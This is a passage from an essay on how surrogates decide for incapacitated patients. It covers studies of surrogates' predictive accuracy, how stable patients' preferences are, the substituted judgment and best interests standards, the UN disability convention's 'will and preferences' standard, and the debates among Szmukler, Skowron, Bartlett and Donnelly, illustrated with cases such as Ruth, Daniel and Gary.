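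Agreement was much lower when the question was less familiar. Bryant and colleagues also asked about joining a trial that would gradually assign more patients to whichever treatment was doing better. About half the patients said yes, and surrogates' answers matched theirs 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. The surrogates still rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

### What surrogates do with what they know

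In most accuracy studies, surrogates predict what the patient would choose. In a hospital they have to make a decision, and they may not follow their own predictions. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to imagine a life-threatening illness. A burdensome treatment might restore them to their current health, or might leave them bedbound or unaware of their surroundings. Without it they would die. The chance of success fell in steps from 90 to 10 percent, and participants said at each step whether they would accept the treatment. They did this once for themselves, once on their partner's behalf, and once to predict what their partner would choose.

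On average, people predicted that their partner would choose much as they would themselves. But when they decided for the partner, they accepted treatment at odds about five percentage points worse than they thought the partner would accept, and about seven points worse than they would accept for themselves. Having discussed the subject did not bring people's decisions closer to their predictions, though older participants' decisions were somewhat closer. Because the partners did not take part, the study could measure only whether people followed their own predictions, and those predictions could also have been wrong.

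Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, described a smaller, earlier study in which they tested both members of 12 older couples and interviewed them afterwards. These participants also accepted more treatment for their partner than for themselves. Nobody had told them about substituted judgment, yet most said they had tried to do what their partner would want. When they were unsure what that was, they thought about giving the partner a better chance of living, what they would choose in the partner's place, and their own interests. This suggests that many surrogates accept the standard and turn to other considerations when they do not know what the patient would want.

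Surrogates who had recently made decisions for a patient put less emphasis on preferences. *How Surrogates Decide* (Devnani and colleagues, 2017) analyzed a survey of 362 people who had acted as surrogates for hospital patients aged 65 or older. They rated sixteen decision-making principles and picked the most important, and 78 percent picked one that concerned the patient's well-being rather than the patient's preferences. They may still have considered preferences, since someone can believe that following her mother's wishes is best for her mother. But their choices reverse the official American order of standards, in which best interests come last. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, a study of attitudes to software that predicts patients' choices, five of 26 experienced surrogates said they would not use the software because they decided by the patient's best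 interests.

Surrogates do not always lean towards more treatment. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) gave a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of older hospital patients and varied whether the patient had dementia. The sample was 1,466 people, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*. Respondents were more likely to override a wish for comfort care only if the patient did not have dementia, and more likely to override a wish for life-extending treatment if the patient did. They seem to have followed their own idea of which lives are worth prolonging. If real surrogates do the same, people with dementia who want life-extending treatment have particular reason to worry about how much discretion their surrogates have.

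### Patients change their minds

Researchers who measure surrogates' accuracy treat the patient's answer as correct, but patients often give a different answer later. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found that more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Preferences were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without a serious illness, and refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it.

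Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, were more pessimistic. In 10 of the 25 studies they reviewed, at least half of the patients changed their preferences over time. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because a patient who changes one answer out of ten counts as having changed, though 90 percent of her preferences are stable. Murali and colleagues also found that the number of times researchers asked affected the results, presumably because patients who answer more often have more opportunities to change. Other influences included patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis.

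Only some of these changes in patients' preferences are improvements. A woman who refuses treatment after learning how little it can do for her has a better reason for her choice than she had before. If she refuses during a miserable week and would accept again the week after, her latest answer is not obviously the one to follow. A surrogate who doesn't know why an answer changed cannot tell which answer best represents the patient.

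Changes in patients' preferences also limit how accurate any surrogate could be. If a patient who answers the same questions two years apart gives the same answer 75 percent of the time, a surrogate who had memorized the first set perfectly would be right about the second set only 75 percent of the time. Compared with that limit, surrogates' 68 percent accuracy looks less poor. The comparison is rough, because in most experiments the patient and the surrogate answer at about the same time, but real surrogates often rely on a conversation from years ago. Houts and colleagues found that where the majority's choice shifted over two years, it always shifted towards refusing treatment. So a surrogate who remembers an old request for treatment has weaker evidence than one who remembers an old refusal.

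### How much leeway patients want to give

Many patients do not want others to follow their instructions strictly, so a surrogate who departs from those instructions may still be doing what the patient would want. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 people on dialysis whether they would want to continue it if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so was in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine percent wanted to give no leeway, 19 percent a little, 11 percent a lot and 31 percent complete leeway.

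Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked patients in two large American studies how doctors should decide about resuscitation if the patients lost capacity. The patients, who were very old or seriously ill, could have doctors follow the wishes they had stated or have their family and doctor decide. In both studies, more than 70 percent preferred to leave the decision to their family and doctor.

These answers make the behavior of surrogates look more defensible. If a man wants his wife to use her judgment, she does not necessarily fail to respect him when her decision differs from his answer on a questionnaire. He may trust her to take account of things he could not foresee, or he may care more about how the decision will affect her than about which treatment he gets. But a substantial minority want to give no leeway, and a wife who does not know whether her husband is one of them has to guess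 that too. Patients could easily remove this uncertainty by stating in their directive how strictly others should follow it. This might be more useful than adding more choices about specific treatments, such as ventilators, because it also covers situations that nobody anticipated.

### Why a correct prediction is not a choice

Critics object that even a surrogate's perfect prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy, because exercising autonomy means making a choice and the patient has not made one. Similarly, if a friend knows exactly how a woman would vote and casts a ballot in her name, the vote matches the one she would have cast, but she has not voted. Dworkin had much the same point in mind when he denied that a surrogate can construct a decision out of somebody's habits.

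Medical practice already distinguishes between predicting that a patient would consent and obtaining his consent. A surgeon may discover during an operation that a second procedure would help the patient. If the procedure is not urgent and the patient will wake in an hour, the surgeon should wait and ask him, even if his wife is certain he would agree and has never been wrong about him. There would be no reason to wait if a correct prediction did everything that consent does.

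This objection does not apply to many surrogate decisions. A directive and the appointment of a surrogate are both choices the patient actually made. If a patient gives his wife complete leeway, she acts on his authority even when she predicts his wishes badly. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) proposes replacing substituted judgment and best interests with a distinction between "reports" and "genuine decisions". A daughter who passes on what her mother said about feeding tubes is making a report. If her mother never said anything relevant, the daughter must make her own decision, and according to the objection, nobody should describe that decision as her mother's.

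Despite this objection, a surrogate's prediction can be useful as evidence of what would be good for the patient or of what she cares about. Someone buying a present for a friend likewise tries to predict what the friend would pick, because that is a good way to find something the friend will like, without thinking that this exercises the friend's autonomy. But a prediction used this way has no authority of its own. If better evidence about the patient's good supports a different choice, the surrogate needs some further reason to follow the prediction.

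So a replacement for the usual version of substituted judgment must neither depend on predictions that surrogates cannot make nor treat a hypothetical choice as a real one.

### Giving up the standard

Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008), in *Substituted Judgment*, argued that the evidence had undermined the standard's moral basis and that medicine should look for alternatives. They suggested a best interests standard in which community norms limit what a surrogate may decide, and an approach that builds up a narrative of the patient's life and focuses on her dignity and individuality instead of her autonomy.

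A standard based on community norms easily passes the counterfactual test, since nobody claims that the patient chose anything. It is also surprisingly accurate, because what a community considers reasonable is often what most patients want, and predicting the majority's choice works about as well as asking a surrogate. In ordinary cases, patients might therefore lose little if surrogates stopped trying to predict what they want.

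The losses would fall on people who disagree with the majority. The partners and friend of YD, the English patient they said would want to live, knew that his spiritual beliefs gave him an unusual attitude to life support. A surrogate who is unreliable at predicting choices about ventilators and antibiotics may still know that her brother is a devout Jehovah's Witness. The average accuracy of 68 percent combines cases like these with cases in which the surrogate had no idea. Although that average is a good reason to distrust a surrogate's hunches, it gives little reason to ignore strong evidence of what the patient wants.

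The argument from error rates also has a gap. Researchers can measure how often surrogates mispredict patients' choices by asking patients who have capacity, but they can't produce a similar figure for best interests because people disagree about the right answers. Surrogates could also be misjudging patients' interests a third of the time, and no experiment would show it.

Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) tested the narrative approach more directly in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. They recruited 90 pairs of relatives (married couples, parent and child, or siblings) at a hospital in Saudi Arabia. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by priority, then ranked them again as they thought their relative would. The researchers measured how closely the rankings corresponded, on a scale where 1 means identical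 and 0 means unrelated.

People's predictions resembled their own rankings (0.68) much more than their relative's real ranking (0.42). The match with the relative's ranking fell to 0.26 after the researchers removed the part that came from relatives having similar views. Husbands and wives were the most confident that they could decide for each other, but siblings did better on several measures. The participants were healthy and had an average age of 35, so many had probably never had to think about how a parent or spouse would want to die. Ranking statements is also a limited way to capture a life story. Still, the result counts against the hope that relatives who cannot predict treatment choices will at least know what matters to the patient.

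### From choices to values and interests

Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder (2010), in *Substituted Interests and Best Judgments*, proposed that doctors stop asking relatives what the patient would have chosen and begin by asking what she cared about, how she lived and who was important to her. The doctor explains her illness and the likely results of treatment, and together they judge which option would best serve her interests in light of her own values.

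This divides the work more sensibly. A son may have no idea what his mother would think of dialysis but know that she hated depending on people and would have put up with a lot to see her grandchild born. The doctor knows how dependent dialysis would make her and whether she is likely to live until the birth. In the usual experiment, the son has to combine both kinds of knowledge himself and guess what she would choose. The patient may also misunderstand the treatment described in a short scenario and give an answer that doesn't fit her own values, so a surrogate who fails to match her answer has not necessarily misunderstood her.

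It is less clear that surrogates will make fewer mistakes. Hammami's results suggest that relatives are often wrong about values as well. Values may change less than opinions about particular treatments, but there is little research to confirm this. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of studies on whether preferences last, found only four that examined general goals of care. Surrogates who know a patient's values can also infer the wrong decision from them. Two women who both hate dependence and long to meet a grandchild may choose differently about dialysis because they differ in how much each matters to them.

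Sulmasy and Snyder's proposal avoids the counterfactual objection because it asks relatives to describe the patient as she actually was, and the surrogate and doctor take responsibility for the judgment. But the surrogate now acts for the patient's good, using her values as a guide to it, and can no longer claim simply to be carrying out her will. This is close to section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act, and neither settles whether a patient's past values or her present good should count for more when the two conflict.

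### The life the patient endorsed

In *Clarifying Substituted Judgement* (2015), John Phillips and David Wendler argued that critics had found a fault in the usual interpretation of substituted judgment, not in the standard itself. They proposed the endorsed life approach, under which a surrogate should promote the life that the patient endorsed while she had capacity. The choice she would have made still matters, but as evidence of which treatment fits the way she wanted to live.

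The endorsed life approach is the most direct reply to the counterfactual objection. The surrogate acts on commitments that the patient actually held and lived by. On this view, autonomy includes leading a life of one's own as well as making separate choices, so other people can respect it by helping that life continue in the direction the patient gave it, without pretending that she has decided anything since she lost capacity. A critic can answer that respecting what someone made of her life is still not the same as letting her decide. This is true, but it is compatible with the endorsed life approach. The objection shows that a surrogate cannot exercise a patient's autonomy, but the surrogate can still respect the results of the autonomy the patient exercised earlier.

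The approach gives surrogates better evidence, because people show what they endorse through decades of conduct, but many have never thought about a feeding tube. It also tolerates some mistakes. If two treatments are both compatible with the life a man wanted, a surrogate who picks the one he would not have chosen does him little wrong, although an experiment would record her as inaccurate. But she can still project her own values onto him, as people did in Hammami's study. And in many medical decisions, the life he endorsed will not favor either option. His love of his family, his garden and his independence, for example, does not settle whether he would want another round of chemotherapy.

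The approach suits Ruth's case better than most medical cases, because her forty years of payments are strong evidence that giving was part of the life she endorsed. None of the accuracy studies tested judgments of this kind. The payments are weaker evidence of whether she would have put giving ahead of a room with a garden, since she never had to go without comfort to afford them. They also do not settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser over whether her past values should govern her life now.

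The approach does not cover people like Joseph Saikewicz, who never had the capacity to endorse a way of life in this sense. The traditional order of standards leaves only best interests for them. Yet many people who have never met a legal test of capacity have strong likes, attachments and habits, and can make these clear to anyone who knows them well.

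## 2006 to 2019: the UN disability convention and the standard of will and preferences

A man with a severe learning disability may make it obvious every day that he wants to live with his sister. In most legal systems, a guardian or a judge can still send him somewhere else once an assessor finds that he cannot weigh the decision. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* of 2006 gave people like him a new argument against such decisions. Article 12 requires states to recognize that disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else in every area of life. States must also give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity, and create safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences".

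The negotiators disagreed about whether anyone may ever make a decision for a disabled adult. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* (Donnelly, 2016) reports that they deliberately left the question out of the text. Governments that wanted to keep guardianship could point to the requirement that measures "apply for the shortest time possible", since a time limit makes more sense for taking over someone's decisions than for helping that person make them. By 2016, 159 countries and regional bodies had ratified the convention, 32 of them with declarations or reservations.

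The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a body of experts, monitors the convention and reviews states' reports on their compliance. Its guidance on Article 12, *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, carries authority but does not legally bind states. In it, the Committee took the most radical reading available, that states must abolish substitute decision-making for adults.

### Legal capacity and decision-making capacity

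The Committee's argument depends on separating two meanings of "capacity". Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them. A woman who owns a house holds a right, but she can exercise it only if the law recognizes her when she sells the house. Disabled people most often lack this second part of legal capacity. Decision-making capacity, which the Committee calls mental capacity, is a person's skill at making decisions. A man who judges investments badly can still have full legal capacity to make them, while many married women once had no such legal power, however good their judgment was.

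The Committee described three grounds on which states take away legal capacity: a diagnosis, the bad consequences of a person's choice, and an assessor's finding that the person cannot understand and weigh the relevant information. English law and most modern medical ethics use the third, known as the functional approach, which reformers had regarded as a great improvement on the other two. The Committee rejected all three. It objected to the functional approach because states apply it in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and because assessors presume that they can accurately judge the inner workings of someone else's mind.

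The objection about discrimination has some force. Nobody tests a man without a disability who refuses an operation because of his horoscope, while a woman with a learning disability who refuses it for a better reason may have to prove that she understands what she is refusing. But a state could apply the same test to everyone, including patients briefly delirious after surgery. People with mental disabilities would still fail it more often than others. The Committee would count this as discrimination, whereas its critics think unequal results are acceptable if the test has a legitimate purpose and measures something relevant.

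The objection about other minds is weaker, because courts judge people's intentions and understanding all the time, for instance in murder trials. Assessors make mistakes, but so do the supporters the Committee relies on to interpret what a person wants.

Critics also compare capacity with driving, arguing that a state that refuses a blind woman a driving license does not deny her equality before the law. Defenders of the Committee answer that she needs to get from one place to another, and that the state should help her do so. They contrast her with someone who loses the final say over her own medical treatment and has no other way to get what that say provides. This is a good answer as long as support works. If support fails and the patient still cannot understand what the treatment is, it is unclear what having the final say gives her.

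### What must go and what must replace it

The Committee defined substitute decision-making by three features:

1. The law removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision.
2. Someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, even against her will.
3. The decision-maker goes by what he believes to be her objective best interests and not by her own will and preferences.

The 2014 definition joined these features with "and", so the Committee seemed to condemn only legal systems that had all three. In its *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018), the Committee replaced "and" with "or". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *CRPD corrections and updates*, a commentary by lawyers, notes that the new definition covers far more legal systems, but accepts that the Committee had meant this all along.

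The difference matters for substituted judgment. A Massachusetts judge who asks what a patient would have chosen at least claims not to rely on objective best interests, so the original definition arguably did not cover the doctrine. The corrected definition does, because the law still takes the decision away from the patient. It also covers guardianship that a court imposes on someone who objects, even if the guardian then follows that person's wishes scrupulously.

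To comply, a state must develop support and end guardianship, rather than keep guardianship as a fallback. Under the Committee's conditions, support must be available to everyone at little or no cost, however much help they need and however unusual their way of communicating. The person may refuse support or change supporters at any time. Other people must be able to check who the supporter is and challenge the supporter's actions if they think these don't follow the person's will and preferences. A capacity assessment must not determine who gets support or when an advance directive takes effect. The person herself should state in the directive when it takes effect and when it ends.

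When a person's wishes remain unclear even after a great deal of effort, paragraph 21 requires a decision based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of best interests. The Committee limited this rule to adults. For children, the convention keeps best interests as a primary consideration and also requires giving due weight to the child's views.

The Committee did not define "will" or "preferences", explain what makes one interpretation of them better than another, or give a rule for when a person's will and preferences conflict. It also did not explain how its ban on letting substitute decision-makers consent to treatment fits the hardest cases. When a stranger arrives at a hospital unconscious, for example, someone has to decide whether to operate. Even if the surgeon sincerely tries to interpret the patient's will, the surgeon is still making the decision.

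### Szmukler: a settled will and a passing preference

George Szmukler, a psychiatrist at King's College London, tried to fill the first of these gaps. He defined a person's will as her deeply held and reasonably stable values, and a preference as an inclination she expresses at the moment. The two are usually consistent. If they conflict over something serious, he argued, respecting her autonomy means following her will, so others may sometimes override her preference.

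Daniel, an invented patient, has bipolar disorder. In a manic episode three years ago he stopped sleeping and gave away most of the money he had saved for his children, and he was ashamed of it for months. Once he was well, he wrote that if this happened again, doctors should treat him in the hospital even if he objected. Now he has not slept for three nights, has given his car to a neighbor and says he has never felt better. He refuses to go to the hospital.

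Szmukler would first want friends and doctors to try everything short of force. If Daniel still refused, they would compare the refusal with his will, which the directive states clearly and years of careful saving support. Following the refusal would put the savings at risk again. The greater the threat to what Daniel stands by, the stronger the case for treating him against his present wishes. The doctors should then help him regain the ability to express his will himself as soon as possible. If Daniel had written nothing, they could reconstruct his will from his past conduct and his friends' accounts, though with less confidence.

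This account also changes the meaning of capacity and best interests. Daniel's capacity is in doubt because his present preference departs so far from his will, and his best interests lie in giving effect to that will. Szmukler does not treat every change of values as damage. People's values often shift gradually, and a few people undergo a sudden religious conversion but emerge with a coherent outlook. Someone who has lived with psychosis for decades may also have come to hold new values as her own. For dementia he proposes no general rule and would decide case by case, with the people who care about the person.

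Eilionóir Flynn, an Irish disability lawyer, replied that this brings capacity assessment back. In *The rejection of capacity assessments* (2019), Flynn argued that others cannot use such an assessment to override a person's clearly expressed preference in favour of what they take to be her will. Daniel's refusal is very clear. On this view, his doctors are choosing whichever of his two statements they agree with and calling it his will.

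Flynn is right that the assessment of decision-making capacity returns. A smoker who deeply values his health and lights another cigarette is also acting against his settled values, but nobody would let doctors take the cigarette away. To distinguish Daniel from the smoker, Szmukler has to say that Daniel cannot at present apply his values to the decision, while the smoker can but doesn't. That is a judgment about capacity. Szmukler accepts this, provided the law applies the same test to everyone, whether or not they have a diagnosis.

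Flynn's position does not clearly serve Daniel better. If others must always follow his refusal, he cannot make a plan that protects him from the episodes he fears. The Committee's rule on directives partly solves this, because Daniel could write that his directive takes effect after three sleepless nights and ends when two named friends agree that he is well, so nobody would need to test his capacity. But the Committee also opposes all forced treatment, even in a crisis, so it is uncertain whether his doctors could act on the directive while he was telling them to stop.

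### Interpretation changes people

Szmukler treats a person's will as something for others to discover. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argued that this leaves out half of what happens. The phrase "best interpretation" was not in the Committee's first draft but came from a Canadian disability organization, which pointed out that people cannot always interpret another person's will with certainty, but that some interpretations are better than others. Many readers have since taken "best" to mean "most accurate".

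Skowron begins with ordinary conversation. When a boss tells an employee to do whatever he likes, she probably means that she trusts him. A frightened patient who says the same thing to a nurse may have given up. To understand the sentence, a listener needs some sense of the speaker and the situation, and relies on presumptions that the speaker may correct. Interpretation is therefore something everyone does all the time, rather than a special procedure for people whose wishes are obscure. On this reading, the Committee's standard means that others should include disabled people in the practice.

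When others interpret people's wishes, they also change what those people want. Skowron imagines two friends deciding what to eat. One has no idea, the other mentions that they haven't had fish for a long time, and the first realizes that fish would be perfect. He formed the wish in response to his friend. It would be odd to insist that he had wanted fish all along, and doing so would give his friend credit for something he did himself. Deeper commitments can form in the same way, as when somebody sits up all night with a friend who is considering divorce.

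If conversation can create a will, an accurate interpretation of that will may still be a bad one. Skowron's clearest example is a controlling carer. He asks the woman he looks after whether she is really sure whenever she tries to do something on her own, but never when she relies on him. After some years she loses confidence and no longer wants to be independent. The carer then correctly reports that she prefers to stay at home with him. If accuracy were all that mattered, his interpretation of her will would be the best one.

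Suppose one supporter tells a man about several places where he could live, and another does not. Both may report his preferences correctly, but only the first gave him a chance to want something new. Skowron concludes that the "best" interpretation of a person's will and preferences must be best in its process as well as its result. An interpreter should aim at the truth and respect the other rights in the convention, such as freedom from abuse and the right to live in the community. The interpreter may also base starting presumptions on those rights, for example that a man wants the chance to do paid work, as long as he has an opportunity to say otherwise.

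Skowron tests this on Iris, who has recurrent depression and sometimes believes that anyone who helps her must have a selfish motive. She has managed well for years by taking medication and seeking help when she feels worse. Now she has stopped the medication, says she wants to die and sends the nurses away. People usually mean what they say, but they also usually want to live, and Iris has repeatedly acted to overcome her wish to die. The nurses should therefore not take that wish as the whole of her will, and should try to persuade her to accept help. Skowron would allow force only if the law also allowed it for people without disabilities in similar danger. Force would also require a realistic prospect that she would then accept uncoerced support that might change her mind, or that others could resolve a genuine doubt about what she wants.

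These conditions would restrain hospitals less than they seem to. Most suicidal people might change their minds, so staff could nearly always claim that this was a realistic prospect, and could claim it again after failing to change a person's mind the first time. Skowron would need to limit how long staff may keep trying.

Another of his examples, Gary, shows the limits of interpretation. Gary has a severe learning disability, enjoys his life and is terrified of hospitals. He probably has pneumonia, which doctors can treat only in a hospital. However much support he gets, he may be unable to choose between his wish to live and his wish to stay away. Szmukler's distinction could lead an interpreter to call the wish to live Gary's will and the fear a mere preference. Skowron thinks this would be misleading, because Gary has not resolved the conflict himself. The interpreter may have to choose,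 but should admit that the choice is the interpreter's own.

The judge who moved EF, the man who needed dialysis and wanted to stay with his father, faced nearly the same conflict. He based the decision on EF's best interests, which made it clear that he was overriding one of EF's wishes. Under a standard of will and preferences, a less candid judge could have said that EF really wanted to go.

### How it differs from substituted judgment

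Best interpretation and substituted judgment can look alike, because both direct attention to the person's own outlook. They differ on four practical points.

| | Substituted judgment | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of incapacity | The surrogate may decide only after one | Nobody has to make one |
| Present wishes | Evidence of what she would choose with capacity | Count in their own right |
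| Will unknown | The surrogate turns to best interests | The interpreter must still look for her will |
| Harmful choice | The surrogate follows it if she would have made it with capacity | Supporters may argue with her, but her good alone is no reason to overrule her |

Because best interpretation has no capacity threshold, it is more respectful than substituted judgment but also harder to limit. Under substituted judgment, other people's theories about what a person really wants cannot override her decisions if she passes the capacity test. Without the test, a family could in principle apply such theories to anyone. The Committee tries to prevent this by insisting that the person can always refuse support, but a supporter can get round that safeguard if free to decide that her refusal does not express her true will.

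The clearest advantage of best interpretation over substituted judgment is its treatment of present wishes. Substituted judgment requires a surrogate to imagine the person with capacity. For Joseph Saikewicz, the man with leukemia who had never been able to use language, that meant imagining somebody else. Best interpretation requires the interpreter to imagine only that the same man could tell people what he wants. His likes and fears, which are obstacles to imagining him with capacity, then become direct evidence of his wishes. The decision about his chemotherapy would still have been hard, because he could not have had a view about remission, but his fear of strangers and restraint would clearly have counted.

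It also suits John Storar, the cancer patient who disliked his blood transfusions but liked the walks they made possible. An interpreter would have had to weigh both, and might have learned which mattered more to him by watching how he behaved before and after each transfusion over several weeks.

Donnelly thinks the standard becomes dangerous when nobody can tell what a person wants. On simple matters, an interpreter can presume that someone would like to be warm, comfortable and well fed, but on harder ones even the most devoted people may not know. The philosopher Eva Kittay has written that when her daughter, who has profound disabilities, falls ill, neither she nor her daughter's longtime carer can tell what hurts. Donnelly argues that a law requiring them to find the daughter's will would push them into "legal subterfuge", because they would have to present their own decision as hers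 and she could never contradict them. American critics had made the same complaint about substituted judgment.

Skowron grants that this is a powerful criticism if "best" means "most accurate", but thinks it may not apply to a standard that concerns the process of interpretation. He is probably right that interpreters can keep including a person even when they do not know what she wants. They can watch her, try things and stop when she pulls away. But if the daughter needs an operation tonight, the process ends without an answer and someone has to choose for her. Skowron agrees with Donnelly that whoever does so must say openly that they are choosing.

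The standards differ less neatly on harmful choices than the table suggests. The Committee defends a "right to take risks and make mistakes", so supporters cannot stop a woman from making a bargain merely because it is bad. Substituted judgment would let a surrogate stop it if she would have refused it with capacity. But substituted judgment can also be harsher. A surrogate who looks only at Margo's old values would withhold her antibiotics, even though she is happy and takes her pills without complaint. An interpreter who takes her present wishes seriously would have good reason to give her the antibiotics.

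### The psychiatrists' objections

In its *WPA Position Statement on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2017), the World Psychiatric Association called the Committee's reading unconvincing and potentially extremely harmful to disabled people. It gave three examples: a person with dementia who is persuaded to give away her savings, a delirious patient who refuses life-saving treatment, and a severely depressed person whose hopelessness leads her to plan suicide. The Association wanted to keep treatment without consent and substitute decision-making for such cases, subject to narrow criteria, hearings, access to lawyers, appeals and regular review. It asked the Committee to reconsider its reading.

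*Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, a 2022 article on law in the United Kingdom and Ireland, discusses the legal scholar John Dawson's argument that different rights in the convention are inconsistent with one another. For example, a patient has a right to the highest attainable standard of health and a right to decide, but a delirious man who refuses treatment that would end his delirium cannot enjoy both.

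Peter Bartlett, a professor of mental health law, thought the critics were looking at too small a part of the problem. In *Will and preferences in the overall CRPD project*, Bartlett (2019) recalled that states wanted a convention because the existing human rights system had left many people with mental disabilities in deplorable institutions, while many outside them were poor, badly housed, out of work and exposed to violence. Well-meaning states had treated them as people to manage. Bartlett thought the Committee's position was open to criticism, but he wanted its critics to propose something better than the arrangements that had failed. He added that a right to decide is of little use to someone with no options to choose between.

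Bartlett thought that Szmukler and the Committee were closer than either side admitted, since both would base hard cases on the best available account of the person's will and preferences. They disagreed mainly about which cases are hard. But Bartlett doubted that psychiatrists were the right people to interpret patients' wishes, because their profession had helped run the old system for generations and had not shown it was ready to give up control.

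Bartlett's argument is persuasive about the system as a whole, because better housing and trusted supporters would probably prevent many of the crises in which doctors now use force. But they don't settle what to do for the delirious patient, who needs a decision within the hour. For him, Szmukler's approach or a short intervention of the kind Skowron allows is more plausible than an absolute ban, especially since he is likely to recover in a few days and want to know why nobody treated him.

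The dementia example is a weaker objection than it seems, because the Committee requires safeguards against undue influence, which it recognizes by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. A court could cancel a sale obtained by deceit without taking away the woman's power to make other contracts. The harder case is a woman who cheerfully gives her savings to a new friend who has told no lies. Others could stop her only by judging that she does not understand what she is doing or that the gift is bad for her, and the Committee rules out both grounds.

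Other international bodies have not gone as far as the Committee. In 2014, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate treaty on civil and political rights, accepted that a state may detain someone as a last resort to protect them from serious harm or prevent injury to others. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland could refuse to let a man with an intellectual disability live where he wanted, because he could not understand the implications of the choice. When Ireland ratified the disability convention in 2018, it declared that it understood the convention to permit substitute decision-making with safeguards, and reserved the right to continue the practice if that interpretation was wrong.

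The Committee has not softened its view of guardianship. The International Disability Alliance's (2025) compilation of its findings on Article 12 includes criticism of Finland in 2025 for having many disabled people under guardianship and doing too little to replace substitute decision-making with support. The Committee did retreat slightly on a related matter. In its 2017 review of the United Kingdom, it objected to substitute decisions to withdraw life-sustaining treatment as inconsistent with disabled people's right to life. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy, an advance version described that right as absolute, but the final version did not. An absolute right would have been hard to reconcile with the Committee's own standard. A judge allowed doctors to stop feeding Paul Briggs, the English police officer, whose values led him to reject life in his condition. Continuing to feed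 him would have meant ignoring the best interpretation of his will.

### Should the law drop best interests?

Donnelly shares much of the Committee's outlook. Someone who fails a capacity test can still have values and a sense of who she is, so respect for autonomy is a reason to help her live by them. Donnelly also appeals to dignity. People once gave special weight to the wishes of nobles, and the modern idea of human dignity extends the rank of a noble to everybody. On this view, a care home can wrong a resident by taking no interest in what she wants, even if nobody forces her to do anything.

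The same values explain why Donnelly would not abolish substitute decision-making. Support will sometimes be poor because money is short or the supporter is not capable enough, and some decisions cannot wait until trust is built. Other people may also have manipulated the person. In such cases, following the person's stated wishes may not respect their autonomy at all. Giving in to someone's wishes can also be a form of indifference. Donnelly describes a person who lives in extreme self-neglect and rejects every offer of help and every attempt to talk. She argues that dignity requires someone to intervene respectfully, even though leaving that person alone would be easy.

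She prefers the approach of an English judge in the case of Manuela Sykes, who had dementia and wanted to return to the flat that had been her home for sixty years. The local authority, an independent psychiatrist and her nieces thought on balance that she should stay in care. District Judge Eldergill expected problems and some distress, and thought the attempt quite likely to fail, but he let her go home for a month's trial because she would never have another chance. He could also openly discuss how little money she had and the strain on her elderly carer. An interpreter who had to justify everything as Sykes's own will could not honestly have given those facts as reasons.

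Donnelly would therefore keep substitute decision-making for a limited number of situations and openly call it that, while giving the person's wishes more weight and strengthening the duty to provide support. But she would drop the phrase "best interests". She suspects that people who hear it still think of what professionals believe is good for a patient, despite what section 4 of the English Act now requires them to consider. Replacing it with "will and preferences" would also mislead, since some decisions rest on other grounds. She suggests referring instead to a duty to respect the person's rights.

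Donnelly admits that "rights" is about as vague as "best interests". Judges who wanted to protect EF could have cited his right to life, and his father could have cited his right to a home and family. The new phrase might change people's attitude when they decide, but Donnelly's argument for openness matters more than the one about vocabulary. If a law names the decision-maker and requires an explanation for any departure from what the disabled person wants, others can challenge that explanation.

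### Ruth and her supporter

Under the Committee's standard, Ruth keeps her legal capacity over all her money, and nobody would first test whether she can decide about the 300 a month. Her supporter has to find out what she wants done with it, and he may not choose the room with the garden on the ground that it would be better for her.

Under Szmukler's approach, the people close to Ruth would have to judge her case on its facts, because the distinction between will and preferences does not clearly decide it. Her forty years of giving look like a settled will and her delight in gardens like a present inclination, which seems to favor the charity. But she has never expressed a preference against giving. Her wish to walk among flowers conflicts with the gift only because her budget can't cover both. Her dementia also will not lift, so she will never recover and thank her supporter for protecting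 her will, as Daniel might thank his doctors.

Skowron's argument bears more directly on what the supporter should do in practice. If he takes Ruth to see the garden and then asks whether she would like to live there, she will say yes. If he shows her a photograph of a child the charity has helped and asks whether to keep sending money, she will probably say yes to that too. He could report either answer accurately, but he would have helped to produce it. A fair process would show her both options, using things she can see and hold, and vary their order from day to day. Someone with no stake in the result should be there, particularly if the supporter expects to inherit her money. The supporter should also offer options nobody has considered, such as a smaller gift along with more frequent visits to a garden.

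Her reactions may become more consistent. She might keep the photograph by her bed and ask about the child, or push it away each time and look for her coat. Either would be evidence of what she wants now, and the supporter should follow it even if it disappoints him. If she keeps saying yes to everything, he will be in the same position as Gary's interpreter. He could reasonably choose the garden, since it is the only option whose effect on her he can see for himself, but he would have to tell her friends that he made the choice, not Ruth.

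## 2015 to 2026: supported decision-making in law and in practice

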